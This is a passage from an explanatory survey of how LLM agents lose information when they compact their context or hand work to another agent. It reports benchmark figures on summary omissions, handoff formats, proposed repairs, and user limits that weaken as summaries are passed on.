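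4. The software builds a new context from the system prompt s (the developer's instructions), the summary in a fixed template u, and the last k steps word for word: s ⊕ u(S<sub>t</sub>) ⊕ (z<sub>t−k+1</sub>, …, z<sub>t</sub>). The sign ⊕ means joining texts together, and k is normally 2.
5. The agent carries on from there. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 4,000 of summary and 6,000 for the last two steps, it restarts from 12,000.

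In this example, the summary replaces 172,000 tokens with 4,000, about 2% of the original length. The agent can then add another 168,000 tokens before the next compaction, so a task that produces a million tokens goes through five. From the second compaction on, the model summarises an earlier summary along with the newer steps. The next section covers the added effect of this repetition.

The formula has no separate place for the user's request, so the summary keeps it only as part of its description of the goal. Other systems keep the original request word for word. Instructions the user gives later in the task are more likely to be lost, as a later section describes.

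### Why agents compact before the window is full

Accuracy tends to fall as the context grows, which researchers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Du and colleagues in which accuracy dropped by between 13.9% and 85% even though all the relevant information was still present. The paper also reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

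Length alone may matter less for newer models. In experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles did little harm. But an agent's own history is probably harder to ignore, because it contains mistakes the agent made on the same task.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, compared several ways of managing an agent's context on web research questions. GLM-4.7-Flash answered 36.6% correctly when it kept its whole history, 41.5% when it summarised its work once the context window was 30% full, and 38.2% when the software deleted all its past work at that point. The other two models also scored higher with deletion than with their full history. Part of the advantage came from having more room, because a run that kept its history had to stop once the window was full.

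Compaction usually makes agents perform worse when the whole history would have fitted in the context window. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, ran agents on AppWorld's simulated apps and on office tasks, and forced compaction at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. In three of four settings, the agents solved fewer tasks than with the full history. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 84.1% of tasks to 76.8%.

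### Resuming a successful run from a summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the loss by interrupting runs that had gone well. They had an agent attempt each task three times and kept only the tasks it solved every time. That left 79 searches for obscure facts on the web, 96 software repairs and 25 workplace tasks involving files and tools. Each test then went as follows:

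1. The researchers took a recording of one successful run and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps.
2. A model under test condensed the history before the cut to about a tenth of its length.
3. The software restored the files and tools to their state at the cut. The original agent received the request and the summary, and continued.
4. The agent could take no more steps than the recorded run had needed to finish from that point.

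Twelve models wrote summaries. On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks, all of which it had previously solved three times out of three. Some of the results:

| Model that wrote the summary | Search | Coding | Workplace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
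| GLM 5.2 | 32.9% | 75.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |

The step limit makes the test strict, because an agent fails if it needs even one more step than the recorded run. The summaries also had to be very short. The coding histories averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens at the cut, and a tenth of that is a few hundred tokens. An agent that compacts at 180,000 tokens has much more space for its summary, but also far more to fit in.

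### Why later cuts hurt search and not coding

A later cut leaves more history to condense, and on search tasks the later cuts did more damage. On coding tasks they did less. Chen and colleagues also had the agent resume coding tasks with no history and no summary, either with the files as they stood at the cut or with the original files:

| Cut after | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files from the cut only | Coding, original files only |
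|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% of steps | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% of steps | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A coding agent saves much of its progress in the files it edits. Three quarters of the way through a repair, the agent could finish 71.9% of the tasks from those files alone, without any account of how they were changed. A search agent doesn't change the web pages it reads, so its findings exist only in its context, and anything left out of the summary is lost.

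The step limit probably widens the contrast between search agents and coding agents. A search agent that loses a finding at the last cut has only a quarter of its steps left to find it again, while a coding agent at the same point may only have to run the tests.

The summary made no clear difference at the earliest cut, but at the later cuts it added about 14 points over the files alone. Edited files show what the agent changed, but not which other fixes it tried and rejected, or why.

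Each cut used different tasks, about 26 search tasks and 32 coding tasks. Scores fell steadily on search for nine of the twelve models and rose steadily on coding for ten. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all twelve summarised the same runs and one group of tasks may have been harder. The experiment with the files supports the explanation more directly.

### What omissions and distortions do to the rest of the task

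*Slipstream* found that about 90% of compaction failures in the agent runs it examined came from information that the summary left out. One agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also had the same name. It had partly verified "Tom" and had yet to check "Declan" and "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian, so the agent never returned to Tom, the right answer.

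Other summaries changed the content. A coding agent had finished removing a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. In a third run, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named him as Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent spent the rest of the run searching for the wrong man.

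*CompAct-Bench* links such errors to what agents did next. Among failed runs, those with an important omission were 18.2 percentage points more likely to include repeated work, and those whose summary distorted the goal or a constraint were 10.5 points more likely to include an unverified conclusion. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled were more common in runs that ended early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their steps (46.0%). These are associations among failed runs, so they don't prove that the errors caused the behaviour.

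For a user, an agent that stops too early is probably worse than one that repeats its searches. Repeated searches waste time and money, but an agent that stops because it treats a guess as established gives the user a wrong answer that looks finished.

### How a plan comes back as a fact

Compaction instructions often require more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 examples from published agent software, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, but left out Claude Code because its prompt isn't public. Of the 29, 21 require decisions or next steps. The summarising model therefore has to work out what the agent should do next, and it writes its conclusion into the same text as the facts. When the agent resumes, it can't tell which lines came from a tool's output and which the model added.

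In one AppWorld task, the user asks the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In its summary, the agent turns this into a to-do item about texting the movie list to the friend, Leslie. It then texts all the titles from the user's note, although Leslie had asked for only some of them. The user's request was still in the context window, but the agent followed the more specific line in the summary.

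Min and Chen checked 26,881 entries in summaries written by OpenClaw to see whether each contained information from a tool's output or the previous summary. A model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, made the judgement:

| Section of the summary | Entries without such a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers (file names, dates, addresses) | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
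| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks, partly because Min and Chen don't count the user's request as a source, and OpenClaw automatically copies that request into the section on pending requests. Unsupported entries were also nearly as accurate as supported ones, with 90.6% correct compared with 92.2%.

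A few bad entries can still cause many failures. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that the researchers traced, the action that caused the failure carried out a particular summary entry. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output and another three contradicted the output. The 35 failures are not independent, since nine came from variants of one task. Some of the agents might also have misread the request without a summary.

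Their repair, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent resumes. For each entry, the software retrieves passages from the tool outputs that might support it, and keeps the entry unchanged if Jev estimates the probability that it has a source at 0.5 or more. The software has to repeat this check at every compaction because the summarising model adds new unsupported entries each time, about four per summary among the decisions and to-do items.

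In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The agent's summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". It failed in two of three runs. Without that summary entry, the agent followed the user's own words and succeeded in all three runs.

This works because each test has a single request that stays in view. In a longer conversation, much of what matters comes from the user's later messages. The filter would need to count those as sources too, or it could delete a preference that the user stated outright. Min and Chen haven't tested that case.

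### Why the same history gives different summaries

Whether a detail survives summarisation is partly luck. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise the same text ten times with the same prompt. The coefficient of variation of the summaries' lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 20% and 34% for 4,000 tokens of history, depending on the model, and between 43% and 172% for 96,000 tokens.

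The summaries also varied in content. The average similarity among a model's ten summaries fell from 0.65–0.83 for the shorter history to 0.47–0.62 for the longer one. Similarity is only a rough guide to which facts survived, since two summaries can be very similar even when one lacks the detail that matters.

Summaries also grew much more slowly than the text they covered. On average, the models wrote about 1,000 tokens for a history of 2,000 and about 3,000 for a history of 98,000, so summary length fell from 48% to 3% of the history. Cim and colleagues conclude that asking for more detail barely helps, but some of their own figures suggest otherwise. With gpt-oss-120B, changing the prompt from "concise" to "very detailed" raised summary length from 0.8% to 4.2% of the history on one benchmark.

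One proposal is to divide the history into blocks and summarise each one separately, with the earlier text still in view. With blocks of 4,000 tokens and the concise prompt, gpt-oss-120B kept about 12% of the same history. Answers to questions about the text became more accurate as the blocks got smaller. However, the summary is longer, so it fills up the window sooner and brings back some of the problems of a long context.

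All four models are old, and newer ones may be steadier, but the choice of summariser still makes a difference with more recent models. In *CompactionRL*, the same coding agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of its tasks depending on which of three models wrote its summaries.

### Repairs that change how or when the agent compacts

Normally the agent waits while a model writes the summary. Slipstream lets it keep working from the full history, usually for two to four steps. A judging model then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the software corrects the summary before using it. The gain in accuracy comes from this check, since running the two processes in parallel without it left accuracy roughly unchanged. Running them in parallel does reduce the time per task, by between 11% and 40%.

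The check covers only what the agent needs soon. In the coding tests, 88% of compaction errors first showed up within three steps. But if the agent doesn't need the fact about the wheelchair until it makes a booking 50 steps later, the next few steps probably won't reveal that the fact is missing from the summary.

An agent that summarises its work halfway through an argument can also lose the half it has finished. Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems through repeated summaries at fixed intervals. The answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times.

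SelfCompact regularly asks the agent whether this is a good moment to compact its context. It provides a short list of criteria, which favour compacting when the agent has settled a sub-question and count against it when the agent is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. The agent has to support its answer with quotations from its history. With the criteria, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 46.4% on web research. When it chose freely without them, it averaged 41.0%, slightly less than with a fixed trigger.

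### Training a model to write better summaries

CompactionRL trains a model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights so that behaviour leading to a reward becomes more likely. The model works through coding tasks, summarising its context as it goes, and is rewarded for solving them. The same reward applies to the words of the summaries, so the model learns to write summaries that help it solve the tasks.

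With GLM-4.5-Air, training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 59.8% to 66.4%. Most of that gain came from training the steps other than summarising, which alone raised the score to 64.5%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command line, nearly all of the improvement came from training the summaries. The trained summaries became longer and more detailed, while summaries became shorter when the model received no reward for them.

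The developers also used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, which ranked ninth of the twelve summarisers in *CompAct-Bench*. This may not be a fair test of the training, because the benchmark fixed the length of the model's summaries and gave them to a different agent. But the result suggests that learning to write notes for oneself may not carry over to writing them for others.

A reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which summary helped. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. After a compaction, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to each next token when it has the summary with those it assigns when it has the original history:

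D = Σ KL( π(· | summary, x) ‖ π(· | full history, x) )

π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and x is the text produced since the compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The sum runs over every token the agent writes until the next compaction. Training rewards both task success and a low D, so it favours summaries that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

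This treats the agent's behaviour with the full history as the standard to match. But the full history may contain wrong turns, which compaction can usefully remove, and a summary that drops one would raise D. The reward for solving the task has to offset that increase.

### How the gains compare

| Repair | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting unsupported entries, Min and Chen | The same method without deletion | 2.1 to 8.9 points in tasks solved three times out of three |
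| Checking against the next steps (Slipstream), Chen and colleagues | Compaction without a check | 1.3 to 8.8 points |
| Letting the agent choose when (SelfCompact), Li and colleagues | Compaction at 30% of the window | 4.5 to 4.9 points on web research |
| Training through compaction (CompactionRL), Li and colleagues | The untrained model with compaction | 4.9 to 6.7 points |
| Training to preserve behaviour (RECAP), Jiang and colleagues | Training on task success alone | 4.3 to 4.6 points |

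The gains are similar in size, but RECAP improves on a model that has already had reinforcement learning, a harder baseline than CompactionRL's untrained model. Deleting entries made results more consistent but did less to improve them, changing the average share of tasks solved by between −1.0 and +5.3 points. Slipstream's largest gains came with a small model that solved less than a quarter of its coding tasks without the check.

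The first three repairs are the practical ones for someone building an agent on a model they can't retrain. They address different faults and could in principle work together.

### Keeping the record within reach

Compaction removes the old text from the context window, but the software can save the unedited record and give the agent a tool for searching it, so a bad summary no longer makes the loss permanent. *Slipstream* points out that this preserves the information but the agent still has to find it, which is especially hard among many similar fragments.

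The benefit is harder to quantify than the gains in the table. The closest evidence is the coding experiment in *CompAct-Bench*, where an agent without a summary gained 18 to 56 points when its edited files were restored. Those files contained finished work, which is easier to use than a log of everything the agent did. A search agent could get some of the same protection by saving each finding to a file as it goes.

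A searchable record helps only if the agent realises it needs to look. *Keep It InMind* showed that memory systems often missed a fact when the request didn't resemble it, even if they could recall it when asked directly. An agent is in much the same position after compaction. If its summary reads "cheapest venue ruled out, see the email about the lift", it can go back to the email, but it has no reason to search for the venue if the summary never mentions it.

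## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

After compaction, the same agent carries on with its own work. In a handoff, another agent takes over, often running on a different model. Suppose the agent that searched for a workshop venue passes the booking to a second agent. The successor usually receives one of four things, sometimes in combination:

| What the successor receives | In the venue search | What it leaves out |
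|---|---|---|
| Only the files | A spreadsheet of venues and prices | Why the first agent rejected a venue, and which ones it never checked |
| The record | Every page, email and message, in order | Little, apart from reasoning that some providers hide, but the email about the broken lift is one item among hundreds |
| A free note | "Cheapest venue ruled out, book the second one" | Whatever the writer didn't think worth mentioning |
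| Structured fields | Venue, price, capacity, status | Anything without a field, such as a guest's wheelchair |

Agents also hand over work mid-task, when a coordinating agent gives part of it to a helper. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a software-building agent whose coding helper sees only the coordinator's written request and the files already saved. In one case, the program had to read a document from a field named "file_data", but the coordinator left that name out of its requests. The helper wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review.

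This loss is easy to trace because the coordinator had the name but didn't include it in the requests. On most real tasks, nobody can tell whether the writer of a poor note left something out or never knew it.

### Games with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these two explanations using 56 small text games, or "worlds", whose rules the agents had to discover. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move since starting it. If the agent takes three moves without completing the operation, everything stops. The screen explains none of this, and nobody tells the agent the goal.

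One attempt, which Liu calls a life, allows between 13 and 60 moves depending on the world. The agent can earn up to five marks per life, the fifth for reaching the goal. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so a winning sequence of moves rarely works twice. The names in the games are invented words, which keeps models from relying on what they learned in training.

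The rules of each world fit in a note of at most 300 characters. With this "designer's note", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. Liu kept only worlds that passed a test of this kind, so a low score mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than an inability to play.

### One agent against a chain of eight

The main comparison was between a single agent and a chain of eight agents. The single agent played eight lives in one conversation and kept its whole history. Each agent in the chain played one life. Every agent after the first received a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor and wrote a new note after playing. The single agent and the chain faced the same versions in the same order.

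The table gives average marks out of five. The figures for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight, when there had been time to learn. The last column is the loss as a share of what the single agent gained over an agent with no information.

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
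| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched the single agent in its third life or earlier. GPT-6 Luna lost the fewest marks, mainly because it learned little even with its whole history.

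### Splitting the loss into three parts

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. The agent changes after every life, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each new note builds on an earlier note. Liu added two more chains to separate these effects:

| Condition | What each player receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain (R) | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
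| Chain with the record for the writer (C) | A 300-character note | The same, plus the records of all earlier lives |
| Chain with the record for the player (F) | The records of all earlier lives | No note needed |
| Single agent (M) | Its own whole history | No note needed |

Let each letter also stand for the average score in that condition. The total loss is M − R. Adding and subtracting C and F leaves the total unchanged and splits it into three differences:

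M − R = (C − R) + (F − C) + (M − F)

- C − R is the cost of repeated compression. Players in both chains receive 300 characters, but in C the writer can go back to the evidence.
- F − C is the cost of compressing once, since one player gets a note written from the record and the other gets the record itself.
- M − F is the cost of changing the agent. Both players have every screen and action from the earlier lives, but only one of them played those lives.

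On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24. This gives:

2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 − 0.05

Repeated compression therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, even though the record contained only screens and actions, not the earlier agents' reasoning.

Liu ran the same comparison for two other models, each on its own ten worst worlds:

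| Model | Total loss | Repeated compression | Compressing once | Changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 |

Liu attributes 82% of GPT-6 Astra's loss to repeated compression. That share looks large partly because fresh agents outscored the single agent, which reduces the total loss. Repetition accounts for 60% of the 1.80 marks lost to the two kinds of compression together. GPT-5.6 Terra lost slightly more from compressing once, probably because it is worse at summarising a long record.

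Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably also exaggerates the effect. Some of them will have had unlucky chains, which makes R too low and C − R too high. The safer estimate comes from all 56 worlds, where giving GPT-6.1 Sol's writers the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

### Why the record helped and different instructions did not

In a single life in the world with the dials, a player may see only a few combinations of lamps and settings. For example, one player might see a dim lamp and happen to set the dial correctly, while the next sees a blinking lamp and sets it wrongly. Neither can work out the rule alone. If the first player doesn't mention the lamp because it seemed unimportant, the second has nothing to compare with its own experience. A writer with the records of both lives can compare the two observations.

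The notes support this explanation. Liu had a model check them fact by fact against the rules. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain, a correct fact reappeared in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact was added only 14% of the time. The chain mostly kept the facts it had. The problem was that many facts never got into a note at all, whereas in the r<sup>k</sup> model of repeated rewriting, details disappear after someone has written them down. When writers could read the record, their later notes contained 47% of the facts, compared with 24% for ordinary notes on the same worlds.

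The loss was also larger on worlds that took longer to learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never. An agent that can work out a rule in one life can write it down.

Liu also tried changing the instructions to the writer, again with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds:

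| Instruction | Length limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note | 300 characters | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 characters | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 600 characters | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what you verified and record what you can't explain | 1,500 characters | 3.49 | 3.83 |

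None of these helped nearly as much as reading the record at 300 characters. An instruction can't supply observations from lives the writer never saw, though it can change how the writer presents what it knows.

With the plain request, raising the note limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because writers had room to pass on observations they couldn't yet explain. At 1,500 characters, the score was 3.47 when writers also had the record, no better than the ordinary chain. Liu recommends writing every summary from the record, but for this model doing so helped only when notes were very short. Longer tasks produce more evidence, so even a long note may eventually become too small, though the study doesn't test this.

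The worlds are synthetic and small, and Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. The models come from only two providers, and the full three-way split covers only three models. The code isn't public, so other researchers can't rerun the experiment or inspect the worlds. It is also unclear whether people would lose as much. Liu's design follows a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people passing messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals playing alone. The people in the chains may have had an easier job, because they could pass on a route as well as a rule.

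### Taking over a half-finished repair

In real work, the next agent usually inherits more than a note. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent during 75 real software repairs and had another agent finish them. They stopped the first agent, which used the model Qwen, after its first code edit, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points.

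At each point, the successor received the original request and the edited files. In one condition it received nothing else, and in the others it also received the record, a free note or structured notes. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the official tests and the median number of events, which include the agent's actions and the results it got back.

| Successor | Files only | Record | Free note | Structured notes |
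|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Records and notes reduced the successor agent's work by 20% to 59%, but they raised its success rate much less consistently. For Qwen and Gemma, the improvement in success rate with notes was small enough to be due to chance. A successor without any account of earlier work can still inspect the files and rerun the tests, so it often reaches the same result, but more slowly. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort handoff debt.

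The success rates include many easy cases. At 61 of the 181 points, the repair was already complete and the successor only had to leave it intact. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and the first agent hadn't broken anything, successors with only the files completed 13.6% to 23.6% of repairs. The best format for each model raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with no note.

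Records and notes were most useful after a failed test. With either the record or a free note, Devstral's success rate at those points doubled from 19.4% to 38.7%, although there were only 31 such points. As after compaction, the edited files alone don't show what went wrong or why the agent changed them.

Successors given the record started with a median first prompt of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for those given either kind of note and 7,200 for those given only the files. Even so, successors with the record read about half as much text over the whole task as those with only the files, because they had less to rediscover. The comparison doesn't include the work of writing the notes.

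The second agent can rediscover a missing fact about a program by testing it again, because the program will give the same result. A user's remark to the first agent is harder to recover. If she said that one guest uses a wheelchair and the handoff note leaves this out, the booking agent can't find out by running a test.

### Transcript, summary or structured state

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests handoffs that include decisions from a conversation. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 739 invented tasks in which an agent must keep track of a user's choices, continue an order after another agent has changed it, or report on unfinished file work. For example, a user may pick a plan and later change its region, and the agent that takes over must update the region and keep the plan.

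Six models took over either from the end of the transcript or from a structured state, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The two had the same length. The researchers tested more formats with GPT-5.4:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The end of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
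| The whole history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, taken from the answer key | 85.3% |

The prose summary did no better than the unedited end of the conversation. Some summaries were incomplete because the length limit cut them off, and on file tasks the model preparing the structured state was also told which fields the final report would need. On the 429 tasks without these differences, structured state still scored an average of 3.0 points higher than summaries, compared with 5.4 points on all tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote all the summaries and structured states, and a newer model might have written better ones.

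The gap between the last two rows shows how much depends on interpretation. Given the whole history, GPT-5.4 still had to work out what was currently true and what remained to be done.

Compared with the transcript, structured state raised the share of fully correct tasks for all six models, by 7 to 12 points. But when the scoring also required the reported order status to match, five of the six did worse with structured state, by 4 to 10 points, and only GPT-5.4 still did clearly better. Most of those declines could have been due to chance. Under the original scoring, Kimi K2 got more tasks fully correct with structured state but had a lower average score, because it improved on conversations and got worse at using tools.

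In a further 300 tasks, the models had to find the code relevant to a software problem. All six did better with structured state, which kept 93.0% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the end of the transcript.

A successor can also receive the right information and fail to act on it. In one order task, an earlier agent had already changed the delivery address, and only the final report was left to send. The structured state listed the change as complete, but Qwen made it again and never sent the report. Changing an address twice is harmless, but the same mistake with an invoice would mean paying it twice. The researchers found such repeats in only 2 of the 114 runs they checked.

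### Which model hands to which

Passing on the whole record also passes on the first agent's mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through software repairs. They always passed on the edited files but varied how much of the history went with them. The table shows how much of the stronger model's advantage each handoff achieved. At 0%, the result is no better than the weaker model working alone, and at 100% it matches the stronger one.

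| Handoff | Record | Summary by the first model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger, Claude | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger, GPT | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker, Claude | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker, GPT | 79% | 72% | 53% |

A strong model taking over from a weak one did better when it didn't see how the weak model had arrived at its edits, but a weak model taking over from a strong one needed the strong model's account of the work. For the Claude pair, discarding the weak model's edits as well as its history and starting again with the stronger model worked even better. This solved 79.2% of tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of the discarded work, compared with 69.2% at $1.61 when the stronger model continued from the weak model's record.

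This is consistent with *Handoff Debt*, where the record helped every successor. The models in that study were all fairly small, so the successors may have been less able to reconstruct the work on their own and had less to lose from following their predecessors.

Another option is to save the record as a log file that the successor can search. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, compared this with putting the record straight into the successor's context window. These are the success rates on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, when the switch came 30% of the way through the first model's run:

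| Handoff | Record in the context window | Record as a log file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Kimi K3 | 47.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen to GLM-5.3 | 51.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen to GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K3 to Qwen | 69.9% | 56.6% |
| GLM-5.3 to Qwen | 61.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen | 54.9% | 56.6% |

Qwen is the weaker model in every pair. The log file generally worked better when Qwen handed over to a stronger model, perhaps because the successor could look up what it needed without reading every wrong turn. When Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 handed over to Qwen, having the record in view worked better. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed in both directions, and its differences in the table were only two or three tasks. The researchers suspect GPT-5.6 Sol's record is less useful to a successor because OpenAI doesn't reveal the model's full reasoning.

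The better way to hand over the record also depends on the receiving model. In a separate test on command-line tasks, Qwen did slightly better with Kimi K3's record in its context window (86.5% against 84.3%), while GPT-5.6 Luna did better with the log file (85.4% against 80.9%). A developer would therefore have to test each pair of models, and possibly retest it when either changes.

The timing of a handoff can matter more than its format. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to fit peaks in data from a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that identifies materials by how they scatter light. When it handed the work to Qwen after 30% of its run, it hadn't worked out what the horizontal axis measured, and Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. When it handed over after 45%, it had found and checked the conversion to the right coordinates, and Qwen completed the task. Agents in Liu's worlds had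 the same difficulty, since they could pass on a rule only after discovering it.

The researchers trained a small model to spot good moments for a handoff. It checks for a working draft, real feedback on it, and remaining work that is mostly local repairs. Handing over at those moments cut average costs by 65.9%, counting Qwen as free because it can run on a user's own hardware. In 12 of 22 comparisons, the success rate rose, or fell by less than 5% of its original value.

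### What a fixed form cannot hold

Structured notes make the writer cover the same points every time, such as what changed, what the tests showed and what remains uncertain. In one of the repairs that KC and Budathoki examined, the structured notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix, and only the successor that received them succeeded. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. The successor that received them failed, while those that received the record or a free-form note succeeded.

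The agents in *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) pass each other only documents with a fixed layout, not their conversations. Together they build engineering simulations, for example of how a metal shell bends under load. One agent asks the engineer for missing information and writes a specification, a second turns the specification into a plan, and a third builds the simulation from the plan. Every step of the plan has an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. The third agent doesn't receive the original specification, so the plan has to contain everything that agent needs.

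The system produced an answer within 10% of the published value in 16 of 18 runs, with another AI model playing the engineer who answered questions and approved the work. This shows that fixed forms can work, but Lei and colleagues didn't test whether they work better than free-form notes or passing on the whole history.

The faults show where the forms fell short. Eight of them got past the checks on their own step and into the simulation. In two cases, a later step needed a detail that the plan hadn't anticipated, and the agent repaired both. In two others, each step was sound on its own but conflicted with another, and a form that describes steps one at a time has no obvious place to record such a conflict. One of these conflicts was a mismatch of units, which surfaced only when the agent extracted the results. The attempted repair damaged the simulation, and the run ended without an answer.

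A fixed form suits engineering simulations because their designers know in advance that every model needs a geometry, materials and loads, but it is harder to list everything that might matter about a person. Designers could add a field for wheelchair access to a booking form after one bad experience, but the next user might need a venue near a school or away from a former employer. A field for "anything else", like a free note, captures these needs only if the writer realises they matter. The form also needs a place for limits such as "ask me before booking", which can weaken with each handoff.

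MarkovSim partly makes up for this by keeping a searchable history of every attempt, with the reasons for each failure, alongside the plan. When a step fails, the agent can look up which fixes it has already tried, even though the plan has no field for them.

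## How instructions and limits weaken as they are passed on

A limit such as "ask me before booking" doesn't help an agent finish its task. An agent that loses the date or the budget soon gets stuck and has to look for it, but losing the limit just lets it book sooner, without asking. The user usually states the limit once, near the start, and it may not apply to anything for the next hundred steps. By the time a model writes a summary, the limit looks like an old remark unrelated to the current work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that compaction is designed to keep the task going, so it favours goals, progress and next steps.

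A missing limit is also hard to notice. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked 20 questions. Claude answered 8 correctly and said for the other 12 that it no longer had the information. Claude noticed the missing facts because it was asked about them, but an agent that has written an email has no reason to suspect that someone once told it not to send the email.

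### One instruction through three summaries

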